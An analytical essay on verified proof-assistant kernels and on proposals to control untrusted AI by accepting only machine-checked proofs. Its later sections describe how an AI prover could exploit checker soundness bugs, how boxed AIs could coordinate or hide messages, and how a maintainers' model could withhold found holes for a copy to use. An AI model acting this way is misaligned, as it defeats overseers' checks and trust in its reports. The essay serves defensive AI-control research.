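Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2022), in *Candle*, present a clone of HOL Light written in CakeML, a programming language related to OCaml. CakeML's compiler has its own correctness proof, which its developers carried out in the proof assistant HOL4. The argument for Candle has four parts:

1. HOL Light's rules derive only statements that are true when interpreted in terms of sets. This part covers the definition of new constants and types, which Harrison's verification left out.
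2. The kernel's CakeML code follows these rules.
3. No program that a user enters can create a theorem except by calling the kernel.
4. The machine code behaves as the CakeML source prescribes.

The resulting theorem guarantees that every fact the running program exports is valid in higher-order logic, the logic of HOL Light.

The third part matters most against a hostile prover. It closes the OCaml loopholes that let Mark Adams prove False in HOL Light, because CakeML has no counterpart to `Obj.magic` and its programs cannot alter strings in place. Candle's proof covers any program the user enters, including one written to attack the kernel.

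The theorem assumes that a universe of sets large enough to interpret the logic exists, which HOL4 cannot prove because of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. It also assumes that the processor matches a formal model of its instructions and that the operating system's input and output functions behave as described. The program may stop early if it runs out of memory, but this cannot make it export a false theorem.

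In *Fast, Verified Computation for Candle* (2023), Abrahamsson and Myreen added a fast evaluator to Candle's kernel and extended the kernel's correctness proof to cover it. Their work shows that a verified kernel can gain speed without adding unverified code to the trusted base. Rocq's record suggests that such a proof is particularly valuable for fast evaluators.

Candle does not help someone who has a Lean or Rocq proof. Its logic is weaker than Lean's or Rocq's, so some proofs could not be translated without additional axioms.

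### MetaRocq

MetaRocq contains a type checker for Rocq, written and verified in Rocq itself. *Coq Coq Correct!* (Sozeau, Boulier and colleagues, 2020) proved that if this checker assigns a type to a term, the formal rules assign it that type too. Later work proved the converse, that the checker accepts every term the rules allow. While proving this, the team found that Rocq's official type checker rejected some valid terms, and Rocq's developers fixed it in version 8.14.

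The proof assumes normalisation, meaning that the evaluation of every well-typed term eventually stops. The checker evaluates terms to compare them, so without this assumption it might run forever. Normalisation also implies consistency, because a proof of False would have to evaluate to a basic value of type False, and no such value exists. Rocq therefore cannot prove normalisation for its own full logic, and MetaRocq has to assume it.

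MetaRocq's proof does not cover the guard checker, which it treats as an unspecified function and assumes to have certain properties. Stérin's two publicly documented Rocq bugs from March 2026 were both in the guard checker, so MetaRocq's theorem would not have ruled them out. The faulty checks accepted recursions that never end, which would have made MetaRocq's assumption false, and the theorem guarantees nothing in that case, even if its proof is flawless.

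The 2020 paper also excludes template polymorphism and the module system, where Gilbert found the later bug that left universe checking off. Of the 49 fixed bugs on Rocq's list, 31 were in modules, the guard checker, the fast evaluation machines, or built-in numbers and arrays, all of which the verified checker omits or does not fully verify. Another four were in template polymorphism. The theorem is therefore most relevant to the other 14, which include faults in universes and ordinary evaluation.

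Running the verified checker requires translating it from Rocq into an executable program. In *Verified Extraction from Coq to OCaml* (2024), Forster, Sozeau and Tabareau verified this translation down to an intermediate language of the OCaml compiler. Users must still trust the rest of that compiler and OCaml's runtime. MetaRocq's checker has not replaced the official kernel, and Rocq's developers made their 2026 repairs in the unverified OCaml code.

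### Lean4Lean

Lean's developers could not use MetaRocq's assumption of normalisation, because evaluation in Lean does not always stop. Broekhoff explains a construction by Andreas Abel and Thierry Coquand in which a well-typed proof keeps evaluating back to itself. A theorem that assumed normalisation for Lean would therefore be worthless, although the construction does not make Lean inconsistent.

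Carneiro avoids the problem by limiting his checker, lean4lean, to 1,000 nested calls. If a comparison needs more, the checker stops with an error. He then only has to prove that any answer it gives is correct, and the limit is high enough to check all of Mathlib.

The proof covers four central functions, on which the rest of the type checker depends:

- Two functions evaluate expressions, and the result is always equal to the original expression under Lean's rules.
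- The equality test answers "yes" only if the rules prove the two expressions equal.
- The type inference function returns a type that the expression really has.

The work has progressed considerably since December 2024, when Carneiro reported only initial steps towards connecting the code to the theory in an earlier version of the paper. The following month, Broekhoff listed eight stages in verifying Lean and placed Lean at the fifth, a kernel written in Lean. The remaining three were a machine-readable version of the type theory, a soundness proof for the kernel, and a machine-checked consistency proof. By the time of his 2026 talk, *Lean4Lean Mechanizing the Metatheory of Lean*, Carneiro had verified large parts of the type checker.

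The published proof does not yet cover inductive types, projections, or the step that adds a new declaration to the library. Carneiro considers the last gap the most significant, because nobody can use a kernel without that step. The verified part can check an expression against a fixed library, but the proof does not yet guarantee that new declarations are added safely.

Seven of Lean's eight soundness bugs of July and August 2026 involved areas that the proof does not cover: inductive types, projections, the checking of new declarations, the module system and the runtime. The eighth, about universe levels, may also have been in unverified code. Finishing the proof should expose some bugs of this kind. For instance, Lean4lean had copied the official kernel's failure to check phantom parameters, and Carneiro could not have proved that every accepted definition is well-typed while that check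 was missing.

The checker's correctness proof also depends on conjectures about Lean's theory. One is unique typing, the claim that if an expression has two types, the rules prove those types equal. Carneiro thought he had proved this in 2019, but his argument contained an error. He sorted typing arguments into numbered levels and required that putting a level $j$ argument into a level $i$ argument give one of level $\max(i, j)$, but the construction guarantees only level $i + j$. He still believes the conjecture. His consistency result can avoid it, but the checker's correctness proof needs it in some form.

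The repair of the overflow bug creates a more awkward problem. Lean stores in 20 bits how far an expression's variables reach outside it, and Lean can prove that the stored number is always below $2^{20}$, about a million. Carneiro's verification assumes that the stored number is always correct, which is false for a sufficiently large expression. The program crashes before such an expression can exist, but Lean's logic does not model the crash, so the assumption contradicts the bound and Carneiro calls it unsound. He has no reason to exploit it, but an AI prover asked to complete the verification could derive the remaining theorems from the contradiction instead of proving them properly.

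Carneiro hopes the work will also increase confidence in the official C++ kernel, because lean4lean performs the same steps in the same order. But a correct algorithm can still have a faulty C++ implementation, so a theorem about lean4lean is only indirect evidence about the official kernel.

### Metamath Zero

Carneiro also designed Metamath Zero, a proof checker for a deliberately simple logic. In *Metamath Zero* (2020), he reports that it can check Metamath's main library in under 200 milliseconds. He intends to prove the checker correct down to the bytes of the executable.

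The planned theorem is that if the executable receives a proof and a file of axioms and theorem statements, and reports success, then the statements follow from the axioms. It doesn't require the axioms to be consistent, so Gödel's theorem is no obstacle. Metamath Zero can check the proof about its own checker using Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

Carneiro's 2022 doctoral thesis developed a compiler that produces a proof along with each program but did not complete the theorem about the checker, and no finished version seems to have appeared since. A finished checker could serve as a foundation for other systems, provided someone translates their proofs into its logic and confirms that the translated statements keep their meaning.

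| Project | What the proof covers | Main assumptions | Lowest verified level | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candle | the whole program, including code that users enter | a large enough universe of sets; models of the processor and of input and output | machine code | finished |
| MetaRocq | the core type checker | normalisation; a correct guard checker | an OCaml intermediate language | finished for part of Rocq |
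| Lean4Lean | the main type-checking functions | unique typing and related conjectures; one false equation | Lean source code | unfinished |
| Metamath Zero | planned for the whole checker | a model of the processor and operating system | machine code, if finished | unfinished |

### Whether the newer Lean checkers are verified

Two other entries in the Lean Kernel Arena, con-leche and ind-models, are written in Lean, so their developers could prove theorems about them. Breitner's results table does not list either as verified, but the language, version and test results it gives cannot show whether either has been proved correct.

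In the November results, con-leche accepts no invalid proofs, but it declines three of them and six valid ones. Ind-models handles all 247 correctly. Con-leche is also used as a test. Its export is 669 MB, larger than that of Lean's standard library. The size could come from a long correctness proof or from the libraries that con-leche imports.

Lean Kernel Arena uses the label "sound-by-construction" for vow-lean-kernel's policy of declining declarations it does not support, so this label does not refer to a theorem either. A user who needs a verified checker should ask for the exact theorem and the axioms and unproved assumptions it depends on.

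### Random search against a verified compiler

The best-known test of verified software concerned C compilers. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. Each program has only one correct result and prints a checksum of its variables. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and settings, ran the results, and compared the checksums. If the checksums differed, a compiler had produced wrong code.

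Over three years, testing with Csmith found more than 325 compiler bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM. Csmith also found errors in the front end of CompCert, a compiler whose optimisations and code generation Xavier Leroy and others had verified in Coq. They had not verified the front end at the time. Another error was in the formal description of PowerPC processors, which omitted the size limit on a number inside an instruction. CompCert could therefore generate an invalid instruction without violating its correctness theorem, though the assembler caught it.

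Csmith found no errors in CompCert's verified optimisations, though it found optimisation errors in every other compiler tested. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, it had not made CompCert's development version produce wrong code. This is strong evidence because the same search succeeded so often on other compilers. But Csmith searches at random, and a directed search would have targeted the unverified parts and the processor description from the start.

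### Directed search against verified distributed systems

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used more directed methods to study IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three systems that keep data consistent across several computers. The researchers read the code and specifications, looked for the assumptions behind each proof, and wrote tests to violate those assumptions.

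They found 16 bugs:

| Location | Bugs |
|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and files | 11 |
| Specification | 3 |
| Verification tools | 2 |

None of the bugs was in the verified protocols, but some caused servers to crash or return wrong results. The proofs assumed that the small amount of connecting code delivered and stored messages correctly, which it did not always do.

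A fault in the verification tools is the closest counterpart to a kernel bug, since it can let an incorrect program pass as verified. The researchers then built a testing toolkit that focused on these weak areas and could automatically detect 13 of the 16 bugs. Attackers and testers can both use the list of assumptions behind a proof to decide where to look for bugs.

### The fuzzing of lean-zip

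*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on kirancodes.me, describes a 2026 experiment in which the blogger used an AI agent to search for bugs in lean-zip, a file compression program that ten AI agents had written and verified in Lean. One of lean-zip's main theorems guarantees that compressing and then decompressing any file smaller than one gigabyte returns the original data.

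The author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude would not learn the code was verified and give up early. Claude then started 16 fuzzers covering six parts of the program, and wrote 48 files by hand based on known attacks on compression software. In about 19 hours the fuzzers ran 105,823,818 tests. They found four inputs that caused crashes, which led to the discovery of two bugs.

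The first was in the program's archive reader, about which no theorems had been proved. The reader trusted the file size stated in a ZIP archive, so a 156-byte archive with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash.

The second was in Lean's runtime. To store an array of $n$ bytes, the runtime reserves $24 + n$ bytes, but it calculated this sum with 64-bit numbers. At the largest possible $n$, the sum wrapped around:

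$$24 + (2^{64} - 1) \equiv 23 \pmod{2^{64}}$$

The runtime reserved only 23 bytes, but the program could then write far more data into that space. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to April 2026, and a developer had proposed a fix when the post appeared.

The fuzzers found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code, but this is limited evidence about its theorems. Lean's type system prevents most memory errors even in programs without a correctness proof, and the tools Claude used mainly detect crashes and memory errors, not wrong output. The compression theorem also concerns files that lean-zip compressed, whereas many of the fuzzers' inputs were damaged or malicious archives.

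Random testing puts only a statistical limit on the error rate. If each random test has a probability $p$ of exposing an error, the chance of seeing none in $n$ tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives $p \approx 3/n$, so 105.8 million tests without an error make an error rate above about one in 35 million unlikely. This limit is of little use against an attacker, who can search for the rare inputs that cause errors. A proof covers those inputs too, as long as its assumptions hold.

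To use the runtime bug to prove False in a checker written in Lean, an attacker would need to control the size of the array that the checker requests. A checker that reads its input in ordinary-sized chunks does not allow this. Still, both this overflow and the reference-counter overflow that Selsam reported in August were in code that every program written in Lean depends on, including lean4lean. Lean4lean would still depend on that code even if its proof were finished.

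### What users still have to trust

A verified checker leaves a smaller trusted base, and its weak points differ from those of an ordinary kernel:

- **The specification.** The formal rules must match the logic that users have in mind, and the theorem they ask for must state what they intend.
- **The parser and printer.** Wiedijk's *Pollack-inconsistency* (2012) shows that several proof assistants could print a theorem in a form that they would read back as a different statement. A valid theorem can then mislead its reader.
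- **The compiler and runtime.** Candle includes its compiler in the proof. MetaRocq does so in part, and lean4lean depends on Lean's compiler and runtime.
- **The operating system and hardware.** A theorem about machine code still assumes that the processor follows its formal model and that no other program changes the checker's memory.
- **The proof assistant that checked the correctness proof.** HOL4 checked Candle's, Rocq checked MetaRocq's, and Lean is checking lean4lean's.

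An honest team is very unlikely to exploit a soundness bug by accident, so the last dependence is a small risk, even though it may look circular and Rocq had such bugs while it was checking MetaRocq. The risk is greater if a powerful AI writes the correctness proof, as AI agents did for lean-zip. The operator should then treat that proof like any other from an untrusted prover.

In the earlier model of several checkers, ten ordinary checkers reduced the limit to 38% against the strongest attacker. With the same 5% chance of a common flaw, one verified checker would do equally well if there were a 35% chance of a usable hole somewhere in what it still trusts. If that chance were 10%, the limit would fall to about 15%. These probabilities are illustrative, but they suggest that a verified checker could help more than many additional unverified ones, even with an imperfect runtime.

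## Proposals to accept only checked proofs from an untrusted AI

If a checker has no usable hole, it doesn't matter who wrote the proof. Several researchers have based plans for controlling dangerous AI on this. They would let an untrusted system work on hard problems but use its answers only after a simple program confirms them.

### A genie behind a filter

In the LessWrong forum post *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, Paul Christiano (paulfchristiano, 2010) compared such an AI to a hostile genie in a bottle. The genie can communicate only through a filter, and its owner can release it or destroy it. The owner wants something a program can check, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about prime numbers.

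Christiano considered it too dangerous to let anyone read the proof, because a valid proof could also contain a threat or a manipulative message. So his filter reports only whether the genie supplied a valid proof. It always reports after exactly ten minutes, so the genie can't use timing to send a message.

The owner can still recover a proof by putting many questions to a series of new genies. The owner first asks whether a genie can find a proof of length 1, then of length 2, and so on. Once the owner knows the length, they ask about the first symbol, then the second, and so on. This takes about two questions per bit. Christiano also sketched a faster method that needs about 80 questions for a proof a trillion symbols long. The slower method gives the owner the shortest proof the genies could find and, among those of equal length, the first in alphabetical order. The genies were supposed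 to have no influence over which proof this was.

The scheme assumed that each genie would rather save itself than help the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that the genies could predict each other's reasoning and coordinate without communicating. They could all deny having found a harmless proof and admit only to one containing a harmful message. Christiano at first defended the scheme but later added a note to the post saying that it "doesn't work at all".

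A kernel bug would cause a different problem, even with honest genies, because the questions lead to the shortest text that the filter accepts, which may not be a valid proof. Suppose the shortest real proof of a theorem takes ten million symbols, but a bug in the checker allows a proof of False in five thousand. The theorem follows from False in one more line, so the search will end at the exploit if the genies can find it. Asking for the shortest proof limits the prover's choice, but it also favors proofs that exploit soundness bugs.

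A companion post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI* (Christiano, 2010), proposed a way to build the bottle using homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer run a program on encrypted data without decrypting it. The AI runs in encrypted form, and its operators destroy it after a fixed time. A program called the arbiter then tests the AI's encrypted output, and the operators decrypt only the result, a single bit. In Christiano's main example, the AI must output a new AI and evidence that it is friendly. If the test succeeds, the operators run the new AI and decrypt its output.

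Encryption keeps the first AI from influencing anyone while it runs, but it can't correct a wrong result from the arbiter. If the arbiter has a soundness bug, the operators will run and listen to a program that the hostile AI designed. Christiano's answer was to keep the arbiter simple and never make it more powerful than its builders can verify.

### Can anyone assume a bug-free checker?

Readers of the genie post argued about this in 2010. DSimon doubted that anyone could make the filter entirely free of bugs, and jimrandomh replied that proof checking is very simple and that "we already have bug-free and exploit-free proof checkers".

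A third reader, jsteinhardt, estimated the probability that a proof checker would contain no errors. He first assumed one error per million lines of code, which gave about 99.9%. After someone showed him data on real software, he changed the rate to one error per 10,000 lines, which he took to be the standard for very good code. At that rate, a 1,000-line checker would have a 90% chance of containing no errors.

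Rocq's record is worse than the corrected figure. The earlier estimate of 12 to 20 latent critical bugs in a kernel of about 18,000 lines works out to seven to eleven per 10,000 lines. The comparison is slightly unfair to Rocq because some of these bugs were outside the kernel. But it also favors Rocq, because jsteinhardt counted errors of every kind, and most errors in a program don't let anyone prove False.

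Another commenter on *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* argued that Gödel's incompleteness theorem makes a secure filter impossible, because any sufficiently powerful system will meet statements it can't handle. This confuses finding proofs with checking them. Gödel showed that some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, but a checker only has to confirm that each step of a given proof follows the rules. As Christiano pointed out, Gödel's argument itself relies on a program that checks proofs correctly.

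In 2010, Christiano also claimed that a provably secure filter for the Riemann hypothesis already existed. This was probably premature, since Candle, the verified version of HOL Light, appeared only in 2022. He strongly believed that the standard axioms of arithmetic are consistent and wrote, "I am OK risking the universe on that assertion."

### Programs that carry their own proofs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) wanted to extend proof checking to nearly everything a powerful AI could do. Their basic tool is proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. In their plan, AI discovers the algorithm and writes both the program and the proof. People keep control of the specification, with help from AI. Secure hardware then checks the proof and refuses to run any program whose proof fails.

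They also apply the idea to physical machines. A DNA synthesiser would not start without a proof that the order was safe, and a graphics processor would not run uncertified AI programs. The AI may write "the code and proof, but not the proof-checker".

Tegmark and Omohundro trust the checker because it is simple. They point to a Metamath verifier with only 300 lines of Python and say that even the most powerful AI can't prove an incorrect theorem. This is true of a valid proof in a consistent system, but the hardware responds to what the checker accepts, and people have found soundness bugs in Metamath verifiers of about this size. If a 300-line checker had as many latent holes per line as Rocq, the chance that it had none would be between 72% and 82%. Metamath's logic is much simpler, so the real chance is probably higher, but the Python interpreter that runs those 300 lines is a far larger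 program.

Tegmark and Omohundro mostly discuss physical faults. They write, "The core of security in this system rests on the hardware that checks proofs." They want devices with sensors for temperature, radiation, pressure and other signs of tampering. A device under attack would warn the rest of the network and erase its cryptographic keys. These defenses would not help against a file that exploits a mistake in the checking program, because the hardware would be working normally.

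The proposals' main argument for requiring proofs also applies to the checker. A computer has finitely many states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a powerful AI may find that way. By this standard, even a short checker that people have read carefully needs its own correctness proof. But a true safety property may have a proof that is too long for anyone to find, so the lack of a known proof doesn't show that a hole exists.

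### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, group this plan with several similar ones. Tegmark and Omohundro are among the seventeen authors. A guaranteed safe system has three parts besides the AI:

- a world model, which describes mathematically what the AI's outputs would do in the world
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
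- a verifier, which shows that the AI or its output meets the specification according to the world model

The AI can't act directly, because the verifier has to approve every output. The verifier can approve an output without a complete proof of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from level 0, which gives no guarantee, to level 10, which gives a proof short enough for people to read. They consider levels 8 to 10 strong enough. At level 9, the verifier gives a reliable upper limit on the probability of failure, and a formal proof lowers this limit to zero.

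They write in a footnote that finding a safe program and its proof is hard, but that a few hundred lines of human-written code can check the proof, so people need to understand only those lines. They again cite Metamath.

Elsewhere, however, the paper rejects testing as a guarantee for AI systems because an adversary might be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs. Testers examined ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The same objection applies to a proof checker that its developers have only tested.

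A possible hole also weakens the numbers that a guaranteed safe system can offer. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example in which the world model is wrong with a probability of at most $\varepsilon$ at each of $n$ steps. A policy with a valid safety proof then stays safe with a probability of at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. If there is also a probability $\delta$ that the prover has exploited the checker, the limit becomes

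$$(1-\delta)(1-\varepsilon)^n.$$

If $\varepsilon$ is one in a million and there are 1,000 steps, the original limit is 99.9%. A 5% chance of an exploit lowers it to 94.9%. A better world model could then raise the limit by at most 0.1 percentage points.

Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest training an AI that interacts only with a theorem prover and can only add to a library of formal facts. They expect it to have no meaningful influence on the outside world. That depends heavily on the theorem prover, because Lean runs programs contained in the files it processes, and some of Rocq's past bugs allowed arbitrary code execution. Such an AI would need a sandbox, or a plain data format instead of a full proof assistant.

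### Objections that don't depend on the checker

Yudkowsky had a more basic doubt about Christiano's box. He expected proofs to help well-meaning programmers keep an AI friendly while it repeatedly modified itself, but he thought verifying a finished AI from a hostile superintelligence would require much stronger methods. He thought it very unlikely that people would have these methods before they could build a friendly AI themselves. Christiano replied that Yudkowsky underestimated how much it helps to let a superintelligence write the proof. He argued that people need only a formal language that can express friendliness, though he admitted that this might be just as hard.

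*On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, who doubts that provably safe AI is feasible. He says a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when physicists next revise their theories. Dalrymple and colleagues answer this kind of objection by saying that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every other safety method also relies on assumptions about the world, usually without stating them. The second point is fair as a comparison between methods, but the assumptions could still be false.

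These objections matter less when the AI only proves theorems. The Riemann hypothesis needs no model of the world, and its formal statement is short enough for experts to check, so the checker is one of the main remaining risks in pure mathematics. By contrast, a proof that an AI system will never harm anyone could fail because its specification or world model is wrong, even if the kernel has no bugs.

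More recent work, such as the Lean manual's advice on AI proofs and de Moura's case for several kernels, treats kernel bugs as a practical problem. There are also two arguments that even a single kernel would be safe in the long run, either because its bugs will eventually run out or because its maintainers will find them before an untrusted AI does.

### Will the bugs run out?

A small program can contain only a limited number of mistakes. Infinitely many inputs may exploit a single mistake, but one repair blocks them all. If every repair removes a mistake and nobody adds new ones, the repairs must eventually end.

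Repairs don't always work the first time. Rocq's developers had to repair template polymorphism four times. New features, such as those in version 8.13, also introduce bugs.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose each release adds $a$ new holes on average, and the maintainers then find and repair a fraction $q$ of all the holes present. In the long run, the average number left after each round, $B$, satisfies

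$$B = (1-q)(B+a), \qquad\text{so}\qquad B = \frac{a(1-q)}{q}.$$

| Fraction found per release | Holes left, with one new hole per release | Holes left, with one new hole per ten releases |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.4 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.1 |
| 90% | 0.11 | 0.011 |

The number of holes settles at a level that depends on how fast the kernel changes and how well its maintainers search. If a fraction $r$ of repairs create a new hole, $q$ becomes $q(1-r)$ in the formula.

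In a frozen kernel, $a$ is zero, so the number of holes shrinks towards zero. If each round found half of the remaining holes, eight holes would fall to an average of 0.25 after five rounds. But this again assumes that all holes are equally easy to find. A stronger model may find several more in a kernel that looked finished, as happened to Lean between March and July 2026.

Rewriting a kernel may remove old bugs that nobody has found, but the old code's years of use and repair are little evidence that the new code is sound. Adding to an old kernel has a similar but smaller effect. Lean 3's kernel had a clean record, but Lean 4 added nested inductive types, and the code for them contained the Collatz bug. Lean 3's record may be cleaner partly because nobody searched its kernel with the models of 2026.

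The argument therefore works best for a kernel that hardly changes. Operators could check untrusted proofs with a frozen version that received repairs but no new features, while mathematicians used newer versions. The frozen version would have to reject proofs that used newer kernel features unless someone translated them.

### When the maintainers search first

How much users gain when maintainers search before a release depends on how many holes the maintainers miss. If a kernel has $N$ holes, the maintainers find each with probability $d$, and the attacker finds each remaining one with probability $c$, the chance that the attacker has at least one usable hole is

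$$P = 1 - \bigl(1-(1-d)\,c\bigr)^N.$$

Lean's developers repaired eight soundness bugs in July and August 2026, so this example uses $N = 8$. With $d = 0.9$ and $c = 0.5$, there is a 5% chance that the maintainers miss a given hole and the attacker finds it. The chance that this happens for at least one of the eight holes is $1 - 0.95^8$, or 34%. If the attacker finds every hole the maintainers miss, the chance is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%.

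A 90% success rate leaves a large risk because the attacker needs only one hole. To bring $P$ below 1% with $c = 0.5$, the maintainers would need about a 99.75% chance of finding each hole. The evidence so far doesn't support even 90%. Claude Opus 4.6 found at most 78% of the holes in Rocq, which would make $P$ about 61%, and it did considerably worse on Lean.

The formula treats the two searches as independent, which is too pessimistic if both sides use the same model in the same way, because the attacker would then tend to overlook the same holes as the maintainers. If the attacker's chance of finding each remaining hole were only 10%, $P$ would fall to 8%. Searching first is therefore a good defence against an attacker with the same model and a similar budget. It is much weaker against an attacker with next year's model or a hundred times the budget.

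It also depends on the maintainers' model reporting what it finds. If the model is one of the systems the checker is meant to control, it may withhold a hole to keep it open. The next table again assumes eight holes, and the maintainers' model finds 90% of them. In the middle column, a separate attacker has a 50% chance of finding each hole still open. In the last column, the attacker is a copy of the maintainers' model and also finds every hole that the model withheld.

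| Share of finds withheld | Separate attacker | Attacker that also knows the withheld holes |
|---|---|---|
| none | 34% | 34% |
| one in ten | 55% | 70% |
| half | 92% | 99.6% |
| all | 99.6% | nearly 100% |

These figures assume that the model withholds holes at random. A model acting strategically could find eight holes and report seven, which would make it appear diligent while leaving a copy of it a guaranteed way to get a false proof accepted.

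Maintainers can test for this by adding known bugs to a copy of the kernel and counting how many the model reports. The test doesn't work if the model can distinguish the added bugs from real ones, for example because it has memorized the original code. Searching with a second model from another developer is probably better. If that model finds half of all holes and reports every one it finds, it has a 50% chance of revealing a hole the first model withheld, and the 34% in the first row falls to 18%.

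### Restricting what the prover may submit

Operators can also make the attacker's search harder by accepting fewer kinds of proof.

A cap on length rules out exploits that need enormous inputs, such as the counter overflows that Carneiro and Selsam found in Lean. A short program can generate a huge expression, so the operator has to limit the size of the exported proof as well as the source text, and also the time and memory that the check may use.

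Even with a cap of 10,000 bits, there are about $10^{3010}$ possible inputs, too many for either side to try them all. The cap also does not block short exploits, such as the small proof of False that Gopinathan extracted from the Collatz proof. If it is too tight, it excludes genuine proofs and leaves room only for exploits. An unexpectedly short proof of a hard theorem should therefore make the operator suspicious.

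A simpler logic removes whole groups of bugs. The operator might get some of this benefit without changing proof assistants. A gate in front of Lean could refuse any submission that declares new inductive types, so that the prover could use only types already in the trusted file or the library. This would probably have stopped at least three of the eight Lean exploits, those based on phantom parameters, mismatched recursors and clashing names for nested types. But many honest proofs define their own types and would need rewriting.

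Discarding the proof and keeping only the verdict protects readers from anything hidden in the proof's text. It doesn't make the verdict more reliable, and it destroys evidence that could later show the verdict was wrong. People found the Collatz bug because they could study the proof. This approach also works only when the operator wanted just the verdict. In Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, the hardware can throw away the proof, but it still has to run the AI's program, and the AI controls every detail of that program that the specification leaves open.

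An operator who worries about hidden messages could instead store the proof where only checking programs can read it, then recheck it later with programs that the prover could not have studied. In 2010, jsteinhardt suggested keeping the checker secret from the AI, but he didn't know how to do this if the AI could ask for any information about the outside world. Keeping the checker secret is easier if it is written after the AI has produced the proof.

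The Lean Kernel Arena's results give a rough idea of how well this could work. Its entries accepted invalid proofs in fewer than 1% of the tests, but the most successful invalid proof got past six of the 36 entries. A prover that can't test its exploit on the future checker could still target features that many programmers get wrong. The tests are also public, so a new exploit might get past more entries.

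Later rechecking suits decisions that people can delay or reverse. It would fit well with a proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues to approve an AI system for a limited period, after which the system shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. If each renewal also required the stored proof to pass the newest checkers, an exploit that worked on the first day would also have to work against checkers written later.
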